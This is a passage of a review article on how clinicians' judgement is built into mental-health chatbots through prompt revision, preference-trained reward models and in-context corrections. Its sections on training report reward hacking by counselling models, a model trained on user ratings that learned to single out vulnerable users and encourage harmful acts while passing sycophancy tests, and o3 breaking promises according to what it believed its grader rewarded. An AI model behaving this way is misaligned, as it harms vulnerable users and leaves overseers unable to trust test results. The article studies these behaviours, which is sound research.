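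Wang and colleagues suggest more neutral language, more questions to confirm what the user means, and tighter control over advice. Some of this is easy to put in a prompt, such as a rule that CRBot should ask about the user's doubts whenever the answer is "maybe". Noticing that someone is losing interest is harder because it depends on a pattern across several replies, and a separate observer model like ALLY's might do it better. The researchers did not test a revised version of CRBot, so it is unknown whether any of these suggestions would have satisfied the reviewers.

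### Turning complaints into instructions

In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) turned experts' complaints into specific changes to a prompt. Behavioural activation treats depression by helping people plan activities likely to improve their mood. The team built a GPT-4o chatbot that delivers it to people aged 14 to 29 in a single session of seven phases.

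The team had already refined the prompt during development, with members playing users and clinical experts judging the chatbot's performance. When they gave the model more freedom, it followed the therapy less closely and its replies became inconsistent, so they made it go through the phases in a fixed order. The final prompt set a goal and completion criteria for each phase, gave good and bad examples, and limited messages to 30 words. The format instructions appeared at both the beginning and the end, to make the model less likely to drift from them in a long conversation.

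Ten clinicians who had not helped build the chatbot then assessed 48 sessions with simulated clients. Two were licensed psychotherapists and eight were advanced trainees. They rated the chatbot on 14 components of behavioural activation from 0 to 6, using a fidelity scale that treats 3 as satisfactory. The average was 4.03, and 13 of the 14 components scored above 3. The chatbot did best at assessing mood (5.42) and worst at explaining positive reinforcement, meaning how a reward makes someone more likely to repeat an activity (2.92), and at helping clients track the link between activities and mood (3.02).

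The clinicians also complained that the chatbot accepted almost anything the client proposed. For example, it agreed to an evening nap as an activity without checking whether this was a good idea. In two sessions the client drew it away from the therapy, once by asking general self-help questions and once by repeatedly asking, "What if that doesn't help?" Kuhlmeier and colleagues proposed a change to the prompt for each kind of problem.

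| Problem | Proposed change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation of reinforcement was satisfactory in only 27 of 48 sessions | Smaller steps, with a check before moving on | Explain reinforcement with an analogy, compare natural rewards with chosen ones, then make sure the client has understood |
| Instructions for tracking mood were vague | A fixed template | For each activity, the client notes what they did, when, their mood before and after from 0 to 10, and anything they noticed |
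| The chatbot accepted activities and rewards without checking them | A rule for judging the client's suggestion | If the client chooses food as a reward, accept it but also look for an alternative |
| The client drew the session off course | A rule for returning to the task | Acknowledge the question briefly, then go back to the plan |

They tested none of these changes, which they call hypotheses for future work. The template will probably help, because the model would only have to reproduce it. Smaller steps also leave less to chance. A rule for judging suggestions is more limited, since it covers only the cases its writer thought of. For example, a rule about food wouldn't have caught the evening nap.

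The rule for returning to the task could create a new fault. Someone who keeps asking "What if that doesn't help?" may be expressing hopelessness, a symptom of the depression the session is meant to treat. If the chatbot answers that the plan should help and moves on, it will follow the therapy more faithfully. But it will also resemble CRBot pressing on with a reluctant user, and the psychologists in Iftikhar and colleagues' study might well call it rigid.

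Kuhlmeier and colleagues suggest running the same simulated clients again after each revision. Detecting a change in one component would require a fairly large test. Scores for explaining reinforcement averaged 2.92, with a standard deviation of 2.30. With 48 independently rated sessions for each prompt, the average would have to rise by at least about 1.3 points, to 4.2, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The clinicians would also have to rerate the other 13 components, in case a longer explanation of rewards made something else worse.

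More demanding simulated clients would also help. On scales from 0 to 6, the clinicians rated the simulated clients 2.75 for authenticity and only 1.23 for difficulty. One clinician said that real patients usually start by saying they can't think of any activities. A prompt that works with clients who readily suggest several activities has not been tested on one of the most common problems in this therapy.

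### A suicide-intervention chatbot

In *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a cycle of testing and revision to refine a chatbot for people at much greater risk. They instructed GPT-4 to follow five stages: calming the person, building trust, finding out what had caused the crisis, looking for solutions, and obtaining a commitment to follow the plan and refrain from self-harm for the time being. They call the revision process fine-tuning, but they changed only the prompt and settings such as the temperature, not the model's weights.

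To test a prompt, someone played a person in despair, beginning with a message about standing on the edge of an abyss and gradually revealing more. If a reply departed from the five stages or seemed inappropriate, the team changed the prompt's content, structure or wording. They recorded which changes worked and repeated the cycle until the chatbot consistently followed the procedure.

This cycle checks mainly whether the chatbot follows the procedure. A chatbot could go through all five stages without asking whether the person has a suicide plan or the means to carry it out. Cui and colleagues also don't report how many rounds they needed or how an earlier prompt performed, so readers can't tell what the revisions contributed.

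To evaluate the final version, 20 psychology professionals held a role-played session with the chatbot and then rated eight statements from 1 to 7. The average ratings ranged from 5.93 to 6.33. The only statement under the heading of safety and privacy was about whether the professionals felt their privacy and data were protected. No statement covered whether the chatbot had recognised suicide risk or directed the person to emergency help. Cui and colleagues write that the professionals also rated how accurately the chatbot recognised risk, but the results section gives only the questionnaire scores.

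The ratings are evidence that professionals found the chatbot supportive and easy to use, but not that the final prompt was safe. Cui and colleagues had good reason not to try an unproven system on suicidal people, but they could have learned more from role-play. Testers could have worked through set scenarios, each with a response the chatbot had to give, and scored the results with a rubric such as VERA-MH.

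Simulated clients can't be relied on to disclose suicidal thoughts by chance. Some of Kuhlmeier and colleagues' simulated clients had suicidal thoughts in their profiles, but none mentioned them during a session. The clinicians rated the chatbot 5.90 out of 6 for safe messages, but it never used its crisis instructions.

HopeBot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, used structured prompts to take users through a standard depression questionnaire. When testers sent it simulated suicidal messages, it gave general reassurance and did not direct them to emergency care. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes this case in a review of 21 systems, nine of which used prompt engineering. The most visible failures in the review were in systems that relied mainly on prompts. This comparison is rough, because only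 two of the 21 studies formally monitored adverse events and the others could have missed failures.

One chatbot in the review uses prewritten text, rather than a prompt, to respond to talk of suicide or self-harm. When its software detects such talk, it bypasses the language model and sends the text, which points to crisis lines. Clinicians can check every word in advance, but the safeguard still depends on the software detecting the risk.

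### A randomised trial with 202 people

Changes in symptoms test benefit more directly than experts' ratings do. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured these changes in a randomised trial of a GPT-4o counsellor, reported in *Development and Effectiveness Evaluation of a Large Language Model-Based … Counseling System*. Unlike most of these projects, theirs also compared the refined prompt with a plain one.

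An AI researcher and three qualified counsellors wrote the initial instructions, which covered eight steps of counselling and nine theories and techniques. The counsellors then read dialogues based on 12 test cases and suggested improvements, which the researcher added to the prompt. After seven rounds, the counsellors gave the dialogues an average score of 14.67 out of 20, compared with 8.72 when the prompt simply asked GPT-4o to act as a psychological counsellor. The smallest gain was in professional knowledge and technique, which rose from 1.67 to 2.56 out of 5. The model still tended to offer general suggestions instead of guiding clients to explore the problem themselves.

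These gains are large, but the counsellors who scored the final prompt had also proposed the changes to it. They were likely to approve of a chatbot that did what they had asked for, and they probably knew which version they were reading. They also used the same 12 cases throughout, so the scores don't show how well the prompt would work on new problems.

For the trial, the researchers recruited 202 adults with an average age of 24, who felt distressed but had no diagnosed mental disorder. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used the refined counsellor, which appeared as a woman called Wang Jing, a man called Wang Tao or a robot with no human name. The control group used ordinary GPT-4o under the name "Generative Artificial Intelligence". The researchers asked everyone to chat with their chatbot every day for a week. Participants filled in questionnaires before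 that week, at the end of it and one week later.

| Measure and range | Change after a week, refined counsellor (three groups) | Change after a week, ordinary GPT-4o | Still improved a week later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (0–21) | −2.8 to −3.5 | −0.3 | No |
| Anxiety (0–21) | −2.5 to −3.3 | +0.2 | Yes, by 2.4 to 3.0 |
| Stress (0–21) | −0.7 to −2.4, significant only for the robot | −0.3 | No |
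| Loneliness (3–15) | −1.4 to −3.5 | +0.4 | No |

This is good evidence that the refined counsellor helped in the short term. Random assignment should spread the many distressed people who feel better after a week anyway evenly across the groups, and the control group's scores barely changed. The only lasting benefit, lower anxiety, is less certain. ChinaXiv's English version is a machine translation, and one of its tables shows average anxiety for all participants almost back at its starting level by the last questionnaire. That can't be right if three of the four groups were still 2.4 to 3.0 points better, so the figures need checking against the Chinese original.

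The trial does not show that the seven rounds of refinement produced the benefit, because the groups differed in more than the prompt. People with the refined counsellor had agreed to talk only about psychological problems, while the control group could discuss anything lawful and ethical. Someone who spends a week asking for homework help has less reason to feel better than someone who spends it talking about their worries. Participants could also tell from their chatbot's name whether to expect counselling or a general assistant.

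All three versions of the counsellor in the trial used the same prompt, yet the one with a human name and picture reduced loneliness by more than 3 points, compared with 1.4 for the robot. Differences in presentation may therefore also explain some of the gap between the refined counsellor and "Generative Artificial Intelligence".

Huang, Ding and colleagues could have isolated the effect of refinement by adding a fifth group that talked to a chatbot with the same name, picture and limits on topics, but with only the original one-sentence instruction. If this group had improved just as much, the counsellors' revisions would have raised the quality scores without helping participants feel better.

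*Self-help Psychological Intervention for Young COVID-19-Infected Individuals* reports a similar comparison for problem-solving therapy, which helps people define a problem and plan what to do about it. A GPT-4 chatbot prompted to follow that therapy did better than an ordinary chatbot at identifying and solving problems, but the quality of its relationship with the user was no different. This suggests that a therapy prompt can make a chatbot better at the tasks the prompt describes without making people feel any closer to the chatbot. However, this study also didn't compare a refined prompt with its first draft.

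Trials of more elaborate systems are even harder to interpret as evidence about prompting. Therabot, one of the chatbots in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, used prompts that called for evidence-based strategies. Its developers also trained its models on CBT transcripts prepared by experts and added a separate program to detect crises. During its trial, clinicians supervised all its responses, and staff had to correct it 13 times, including when it gave inappropriate medical advice.

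## Training on experts' preferences

The prompts in these projects described in words how a model should behave. Developers can instead collect replies that experts prefer and train the model on them, which adjusts its weights.

### From ranked pairs to a reward model

Suppose a psychologist reads both replies to the woman who has started drinking again and prefers the reflection to the five tips. That choice makes one training pair. From thousands of such pairs, a reward model learns to give any reply a score. Most reward models of this kind use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

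P(a rater prefers *y<sub>1</sub>* to *y<sub>2</sub>*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y<sub>1</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>2</sub>*)), where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>)

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y<sub>1</sub>* and *y<sub>2</sub>* are two possible replies, and *r* is the score. The further one reply's score is above the other's, the more likely a rater is to prefer it. Equal scores give 50%. If one reply scores 1.4 and the other 0.9, the formula gives a 62% chance that the rater prefers the first. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

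Only differences between the reward model's scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. A high score means raters would probably prefer the reply to the alternatives, not that the reply is safe. If neither reply in a pair asks about suicide, the reward model can't learn from that pair that one of them should have.

The reward model then scores replies in place of the psychologist. For each message, the counselling model writes several replies, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method, skips the reward model and trains the counselling model directly on the pairs.

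### Pairs labelled by GPT-4o and checked by therapists

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built a dataset of such pairs called PsychoCounsel-Preference. With professors of social work and psychiatry, they wrote seven principles for a good reply. Four are basic: empathy, relevance to the client, clarity and avoiding harmful content. The other three are helping clients explore their own thoughts, supporting their autonomy, and matching the reply to how ready they are to change.

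The team collected 26,483 client messages and had four models, drawn from a pool of 20, reply to each one. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. Two replies to the same message could form a pair if their average scores differed by at least one point. This produced 34,329 pairs for training and 2,324 for testing.

Therapists only checked the result. Two psychotherapists judged 200 of the pairs, agreeing with each other on 87% and with GPT-4o's labels on an average of 88.5%. The dataset therefore records GPT-4o's preferences, which the therapists mostly shared. The pairs were also easier to judge because the team had dropped those with similar scores, whereas Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists had to score every reply. Cost probably explains the therapists' limited role. Zhang and colleagues paid each expert $1,500 for the annotations, or about $60 an hour.

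The reward models trained on these pairs picked the preferred reply in about 98% of the test pairs, compared with 87.3% for the best existing reward model. That is also higher than the rate at which the therapists agreed with the labels. The reward models had learned to predict GPT-4o's choices, presumably including some that a therapist would dispute.

The team then used a reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B. In each round, Llama wrote eight replies per message, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the team trained Llama on those pairs with DPO. GPT-4o compared the trained model's replies with its own and preferred the trained model's 87% of the time, up from 29% before training. When the team told the models to match the length of GPT-4o's replies, the figure was 77%, so longer replies explain some of the advantage.

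GPT-4o had also labelled the training data by the same principles, so its judgement alone would be weak evidence. The therapists' judgements are more convincing: they preferred the trained model on nearly every principle, and rated it better at encouraging self-exploration in all 100 comparisons without a length limit. However, they found GPT-4o clearer in 80 of those 100.

One of the paper's examples shows a gap in its seven principles, none of which explicitly calls for a referral. A client has become afraid that relatives will kill them and that strangers are poisoning their food and water. The trained model's reply is warm, asks about other symptoms and offers grounding techniques for anxiety. Neither this reply nor GPT-4o's suggests seeing a doctor, although these fears could be signs of psychosis. Zhang and colleagues write that a therapist should review the model's replies before any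 client sees them.

When they trained models only on the fixed set of pairs, the win rate rose and then fell as training continued. They describe this pattern as a known indicator of reward hacking.

### The reward rises and the counselling gets worse

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with a reward model based on clinical psychologists' judgements. The model learned from about 30,000 samples and was right on 78% of its test set, far below Zhang and colleagues' 98%. The gap is probably because people choose less consistently than a single model does and because Zhang and colleagues had removed the close cases.

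The researchers took a Qwen model that already had some clinical training and updated it 200 times. For each update, the model wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations from a private collection, and the reward model scored them. Its average reward kept rising, but its MindEval score, which the training didn't use, peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and then fell to 3.37.

At the start, almost none of the replies began with "Okay", but by the end about 60% did. A psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to mark one down for opening that way. The opening is a fault only when most replies share it, and a rater who sees one pair at a time can't notice that.

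Other habits spread too, including asking several questions at once, offering several options and explaining why an exercise works without being asked. In one test conversation, the client says that meeting their wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream made them smile. The trained model asks, "What was she like on that first date?"

### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, called Dynalize, keeps the reward model but subtracts points for habits that appear to be exploiting it. It has three parts:

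1. The proposer is a large language model, GLM 5.2. Every five updates, it reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for faults in those that scored above their group's average. It describes a fault as a penalty, such as asking two or more distinct questions in one turn, and must find it in replies to at least two different conversations.
2. The buffer is the list of active penalties. It gains at most one penalty at a time, after a further check for duplicates, and drops a penalty once none of the sampled replies triggers it.
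3. The judge is a smaller language model that checks every new reply against the whole list and answers yes or no for each penalty.

The reward used in training is then

*r<sub>t</sub>* = *r<sub>RM</sub>* − λ Σ *h<sub>j</sub>*

where *r<sub>RM</sub>* is the reward model's score, *h<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the reply triggers penalty *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the weight of each penalty, set at 0.5. Suppose a reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler and asks three questions at once, triggering two penalties. Its reward falls to 1.4 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.4, below a clean reply that scored 0.9. If these were the only two replies in the group, the first would have started 0.25 above the average of 1.15. After the penalties it is 0.25 below the new average of 0.65, so training makes it less likely instead of more.

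With the penalties, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80. The table compares the scores on MindEval's five axes. The late scores are averages over versions of the model saved between updates 150 and 200.

| MindEval axis | Reward model only, at its best | Reward model only, late | With penalties, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
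| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship and alliance | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

About half of the decline without penalties came from the last axis, which covers unnatural and repetitive phrasing. The clinical axes fell less. A developer could also have avoided the decline by stopping the first run at its peak. The late model with penalties scored 0.15 points higher overall than that peak version, but only 0.03 higher on the therapeutic relationship. The penalties still have a practical advantage, because a developer with no reliable outside measure wouldn't know when to stop.

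That outside measure, MindEval, is not very independent here. It is itself scored by a language model, and Pombal and colleagues, who built it, all work at the health company Sword Health, as do most of Baldo and colleagues. Three people worked on both papers. In the main test, GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients and judged the conversations. The penalised model's late lead doesn't depend on that one judge, though. It was 0.45 points when GLM 5.2 judged, and 0.46 and 0.64 points when two other models judged the same conversations.

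The proposer's instructions also overlap with MindEval's last axis. They list formulaic openers and templated structure as typical faults, and responses lose marks on that axis for much the same things. The gain there therefore partly shows that the penalties worked as written. The stronger evidence is that scores on the other four axes also rose, and that a creative-writing experiment with a public reward model and a different benchmark followed the same pattern. In that experiment, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic" when no penalties were applied.

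Some of the penalties are also questionable as counselling. One penalises hedges such as "tell me if this misses the mark", and another penalises offering the client a choice between two ways to continue. An MI coder could well credit both as seeking collaboration. Five of the 20 penalties concern explaining too much, so a response could lose points several times for a single explanation if those penalties were active together. A language model wrote all 20, and the procedure doesn't require a clinician to approve them. Since they are in plain English, though, a clinic could easily add an approval step.

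Baldo and colleagues also tried two obvious fixes that didn't use penalties. In the first, the counselling model held up to four turns of conversation with a simulated client, so that the reward model's input would include any repeated openings. MindEval scores still rose and then fell. In the second, they retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs, each containing a good reply and one with a known fault. Its accuracy barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the counselling model learned mostly different habits that exploited it. Correcting a reward model's known biases may therefore never be enough, although one round of retraining can't establish that.

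### Votes from bystanders and ratings from users

Psychologists' choices are scarce, but online communities produce similar judgements in large numbers. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) used votes from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people in crisis get support from peers. They paired the top 2% of comments with comments from the bottom 15% in the same discussion, and added pairs that ranked popular comments above a model's own drafts. They trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on 4,390 pairs, then on another 675 based on ratings from paid members of the public.

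Other members of the public then rated the final model's replies 4.41 out of 5 for empathy and 4.49 for safety, close to GPT-5-nano's 4.34 and 4.59. The original Reddit comments scored much lower, at 2.95 for safety and 1.94 for building a connection with the poster. This is good news for organisations that need to keep sensitive messages on their own computers. But none of the raters was the person in crisis, and the model's replies had grown to 331 words on average, against 215 for the Reddit comments. Kim, Ajit and colleagues warn that upvotes may reflect what feels good to bystanders.

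LLUMI is intended as a writing aid for peers, and a second version was trained to improve a person's draft. GPT-5-nano wrote the example answers for this training, under instructions to be more supportive and to avoid recommending crisis hotlines. Avoiding hotlines may suit a forum whose members dislike stock phrases, but it also teaches a tool for replying to suicidal people to leave out a referral that somebody may need.

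Developers can also train on users' ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known warning about this. The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the therapy conversations, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them.

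The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies, it learned to pick out those users from hints in their descriptions that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and it answered everyone else properly. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy conversations. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter let through.

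No real users took part, and the descriptions made the vulnerable users unusually easy to identify. But a product with a long chat history or a memory feature might supply similar clues. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did involve real users' ratings, though there is no evidence that it singled out vulnerable people. OpenAI had seen good results from automated tests and a small user trial. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

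Experts' impressions can be more informative than a large number of favourable ratings. But taking the reward from experts doesn't remove the underlying problem, because training still rewards whatever gets a high score.

### Learning to please the grader

A model can pick up a habit like opening with "Okay" without any notion of a grader, because replies with that opening score well and so become more common. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have a more general tendency to change their behaviour according to what they believe their grader rewards.

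Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that left out safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

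| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested, which did not include counselling. The models on sale have also had safety training. If a counselling model learned to act this way, it could follow a safety rubric closely whenever it expected an assessment, and its test scores would then be a poor guide to its conversations with clients.

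### Clinicians' part in ChatGPT's replies to distress

OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 is the largest published effort to build clinicians' judgement into a general assistant. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). They wrote ideal replies, analysed and rated the model's replies, and advised on the company's approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it used in training and testing, and had outside experts review its definitions and policies. It doesn't specify whether it used the clinicians' ratings to train a reward model or only to measure the results.

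| Subject | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Automated score, GPT-5 in August and October | Estimated fall in substandard replies in real use since August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

The clinicians' column is based on more than 1,800 replies and is the best evidence of the three, although it compares GPT-5 with an older model. The automated scores measure how well replies match the guides OpenAI used in training, which makes them weaker evidence even though they look more impressive. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The August scores were therefore bound to be low, and almost any new version would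 probably have improved on them.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That would be a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if half the replies were undesirable, and lower if the split was less even.

Small differences matter at this scale. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If the earlier rate still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have such conversations. OpenAI cautions that these conversations are rare and hard to detect, so its estimates may change considerably.

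Clinicians later helped address risks that no single message reveals. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a note and how long to keep it. In the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the measure of safe replies improved by 50%, but OpenAI doesn't report the rates before and after.

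In September 2026 OpenAI also published a test that outsiders can use. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes it as the work of more than 80 licensed experts. The test covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies, so it could reveal faults that crisis tests miss, such as giving advice too soon to someone who only wants to talk.

The best outside check so far is an August 2026 report by the research organisation Transluce on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions from several companies. Over 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours it measured. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce didn't test what caused the improvement, so clinicians' feedback is only one possible explanation. The remaining faults often appeared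 when a model treated the person's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing that seemed to be about the user's own suicide, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes to the user's family.

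## Why feedback in the prompt changes behaviour

Unlike training, a supervisor's note in the conversation or system prompt leaves the model's weights as they were, and yet the next reply often changes. There are four main explanations:

- The model follows the note as an instruction.
- The note acts on the model's calculations as a temporary change of weights would.
- The model copies what it finds in the context, including the mistake that the note was meant to correct.
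- The note changes the character the model is playing.

More than one of these can be true of the same reply, but they lead to different advice for anyone writing corrections.

### Following the correction

Developers train assistants to follow requests in the prompt, including feedback such as "No tips yet." In Chiu and colleagues' test on counselling dialogue, adding one sentence to the prompt roughly halved GPT-4's problem-solving, which supports this explanation. The same sentence barely affected GPT-3.5, so models differ in how well they use a correction.

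Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, treat learning from feedback as a skill that training can strengthen. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, uses problems whose answers a program can check. One copy of a model plays a student and another plays a teacher who has the solution. If the student answers wrongly, the teacher explains the error without revealing the solution, and the student tries again. The student earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer within the allowed number of turns, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes successful behaviour more likely. Because the student can still earn the full reward after a wrong first answer, it benefits from learning to use the teacher's comments.

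The researchers trained Gemini 2.5 Flash this way on mathematics. With a teacher's help, it then nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult set of mathematics problems. They also tested it with a teacher in three subjects it had not been trained on.

| Percentage solved with a teacher's feedback | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers | Training with language feedback |
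|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Competitive programming | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguistic puzzles | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Ordinary training on single answers made almost no difference, so practice with feedback seems to have taught something separate from mathematics. However, about two-thirds of the average gain came from the linguistic puzzles. On ten further tasks with no teacher, the average score rose from 46.9 to 51.7. The score for eliciting a user's preferences, probably the closest of these tasks to counselling, rose from 29.3 to 32.5.

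On one problem, the original model gave the same wrong formula three times, although the teacher had commented on its reasoning after each of the first two attempts. In another example, a user asked a commercial model to "be concise" after a long answer. The model promised to keep its responses concise but did not shorten the answer. A counselling model could thank its supervisor for the note and keep giving tips, so the supervisor needs to check the next reply rather than rely on the acknowledgement.

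This training makes a model better at using corrections but doesn't preserve any particular correction after the conversation ends. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) goes further by training a model's first answers to match the ones it wrote after criticism. In counselling, that could teach a model to reflect first with the next client, without a note in the prompt.

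Neither method transfers easily, because counselling has no set of correct answers to check replies against. If an automated judge decided when the student had succeeded, the student would learn to use feedback to produce replies that the judge passes. Klissarov and colleagues also ask whether a model trained to accept correction might become more sycophantic. A client's objections appear in the same context as a supervisor's, and a model that gives way to both could drop a sound concern about the client's safety.

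If models simply follow corrections as instructions, a clear, specific correction should work about equally well whether or not the faulty reply is still in the context, and it should change little besides the behaviour it mentions.

### A temporary change of weights

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the rest of the context into a list of numbers for the current token. A small network then multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, *W*, and processes the result further. The supervisor's note affects this network only through what attention gathers.

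Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the block would produce the same output if someone removed the note and changed *W* instead. Let *a* be the list that attention produces without the note, and *a′* the list it produces with the note. The required change is

Δ*W* = *W*(*a′* − *a*)*a*<sup>T</sup> / ‖*a*‖²

where *a*<sup>T</sup> is *a* written as a row and ‖*a*‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the changed matrix by *a* shows why this works. Since *a*<sup>T</sup>*a* equals ‖*a*‖², the result is *Wa* + *W*(*a′* − *a*), which is *Wa′*. The rest of the network therefore receives exactly what it would have received with the note.

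For example, if *a* is (1, 0), *a′* is (1, 2), and *W* leaves every list unchanged, the formula gives a Δ*W* whose only non-zero entry is a 2 in the bottom left corner. With this change, *W* turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), as required, but still leaves (0, 1) unchanged. Δ*W* always has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of the same row. It changes how the network responds to inputs that point at least partly along *a* and has no effect on inputs at right angles to *a*.

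The formula works only if *a* is not zero and the network begins with an ordinary matrix multiplication. Many other matrices would reproduce the note's effect, and the formula gives the smallest. Real models have further parts, including connections that carry a block's input past the attention layer, and these require a second adjustment elsewhere in the block. Dherin and colleagues extended the proof to stacks of such blocks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to every position in the text and to a more exact version of the standard design.

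Both teams checked the mathematics on small models trained to work out a linear rule from examples in the context (linear regression). In Dherin and colleagues' ten-layer model, the outputs with the context and those with changed weights differed by about 0.000001. Neither team tested a model trained on language.

Despite this equivalence, the model never calculates or stores Δ*W*, and its weights stay the same. Δ*W* also differs from token to token, so the value that reproduces the note's effect on one word of a reply would generally be wrong for the next. When someone removes the note, *a′* equals *a* and Δ*W* is zero.

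Dherin and colleagues tried to replace the many changes with one fixed "thought patch" approximating them all. In a single-layer regression model, the patch better matched the context's effect on new questions as they fitted it to more examples, up to 100. If this worked for language models, a service could build a supervisor's note into the weights, but it would have to edit them deliberately because prompting alone does not do this.

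The result gives no reason to expect that a correction will improve a model's next counselling reply. The formula holds for any context and any weights, even the random weights of an untrained model, so it applies equally to a wise correction and a string of nonsense. Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes can be written as steps of gradient descent, the procedure used in training, but they acknowledge that this form is an algebraic consequence of adding changes together. Their regression experiment gives stronger evidence of a likeness to training, because the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as real training updates. It is unknown whether a note about reflective listening produces anything similar.

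### Copying the mistake

A correction usually sits near the mistake it corrects. In the drinking example, the five tips are still in the conversation when the model reads "No tips yet." Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether such a record makes a mistake less likely to recur. The study's measure, called corrective gain, is

*G* = log π(*x* | *C*) − log π(*x* | *C* + record)

where *x* is the mistake, *C* is the context before it, and π is the probability that the model writes *x*. The record contains the mistake and the message reporting that it failed. A positive gain means that the record made the mistake less likely, and a negative gain means that it made the mistake more likely.

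Suppose a counselling model might tell a woman, "Try keeping a diary." Before the model has said this, the sentence has a log-probability of −2.0, or a probability of about 14%. After the model has said it and a supervisor has objected, the log-probability is −1.2, or about 30%. The feedback has raised the log-probability by 0.8, which roughly doubles the chance that the model gives the same tip again.

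This doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to understand the objection. To find out, the researcher replaces the objection with a neutral message, such as "Reply recorded." If the log-probability is then −1.0, or about 37%, the mere presence of the sentence has raised it by 1.0 and the meaning of the objection has lowered it by 0.2. The objection worked, but copying outweighed it. In general,

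−*G* = copying effect + meaning effect

and in this example 0.8 = 1.0 − 0.2.

Gumaan measured these effects in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights. The models used software tools in a simulated office, and three also repaired short Python programs. Gumaan gave every model the same failed actions, made by introducing errors into correct ones.

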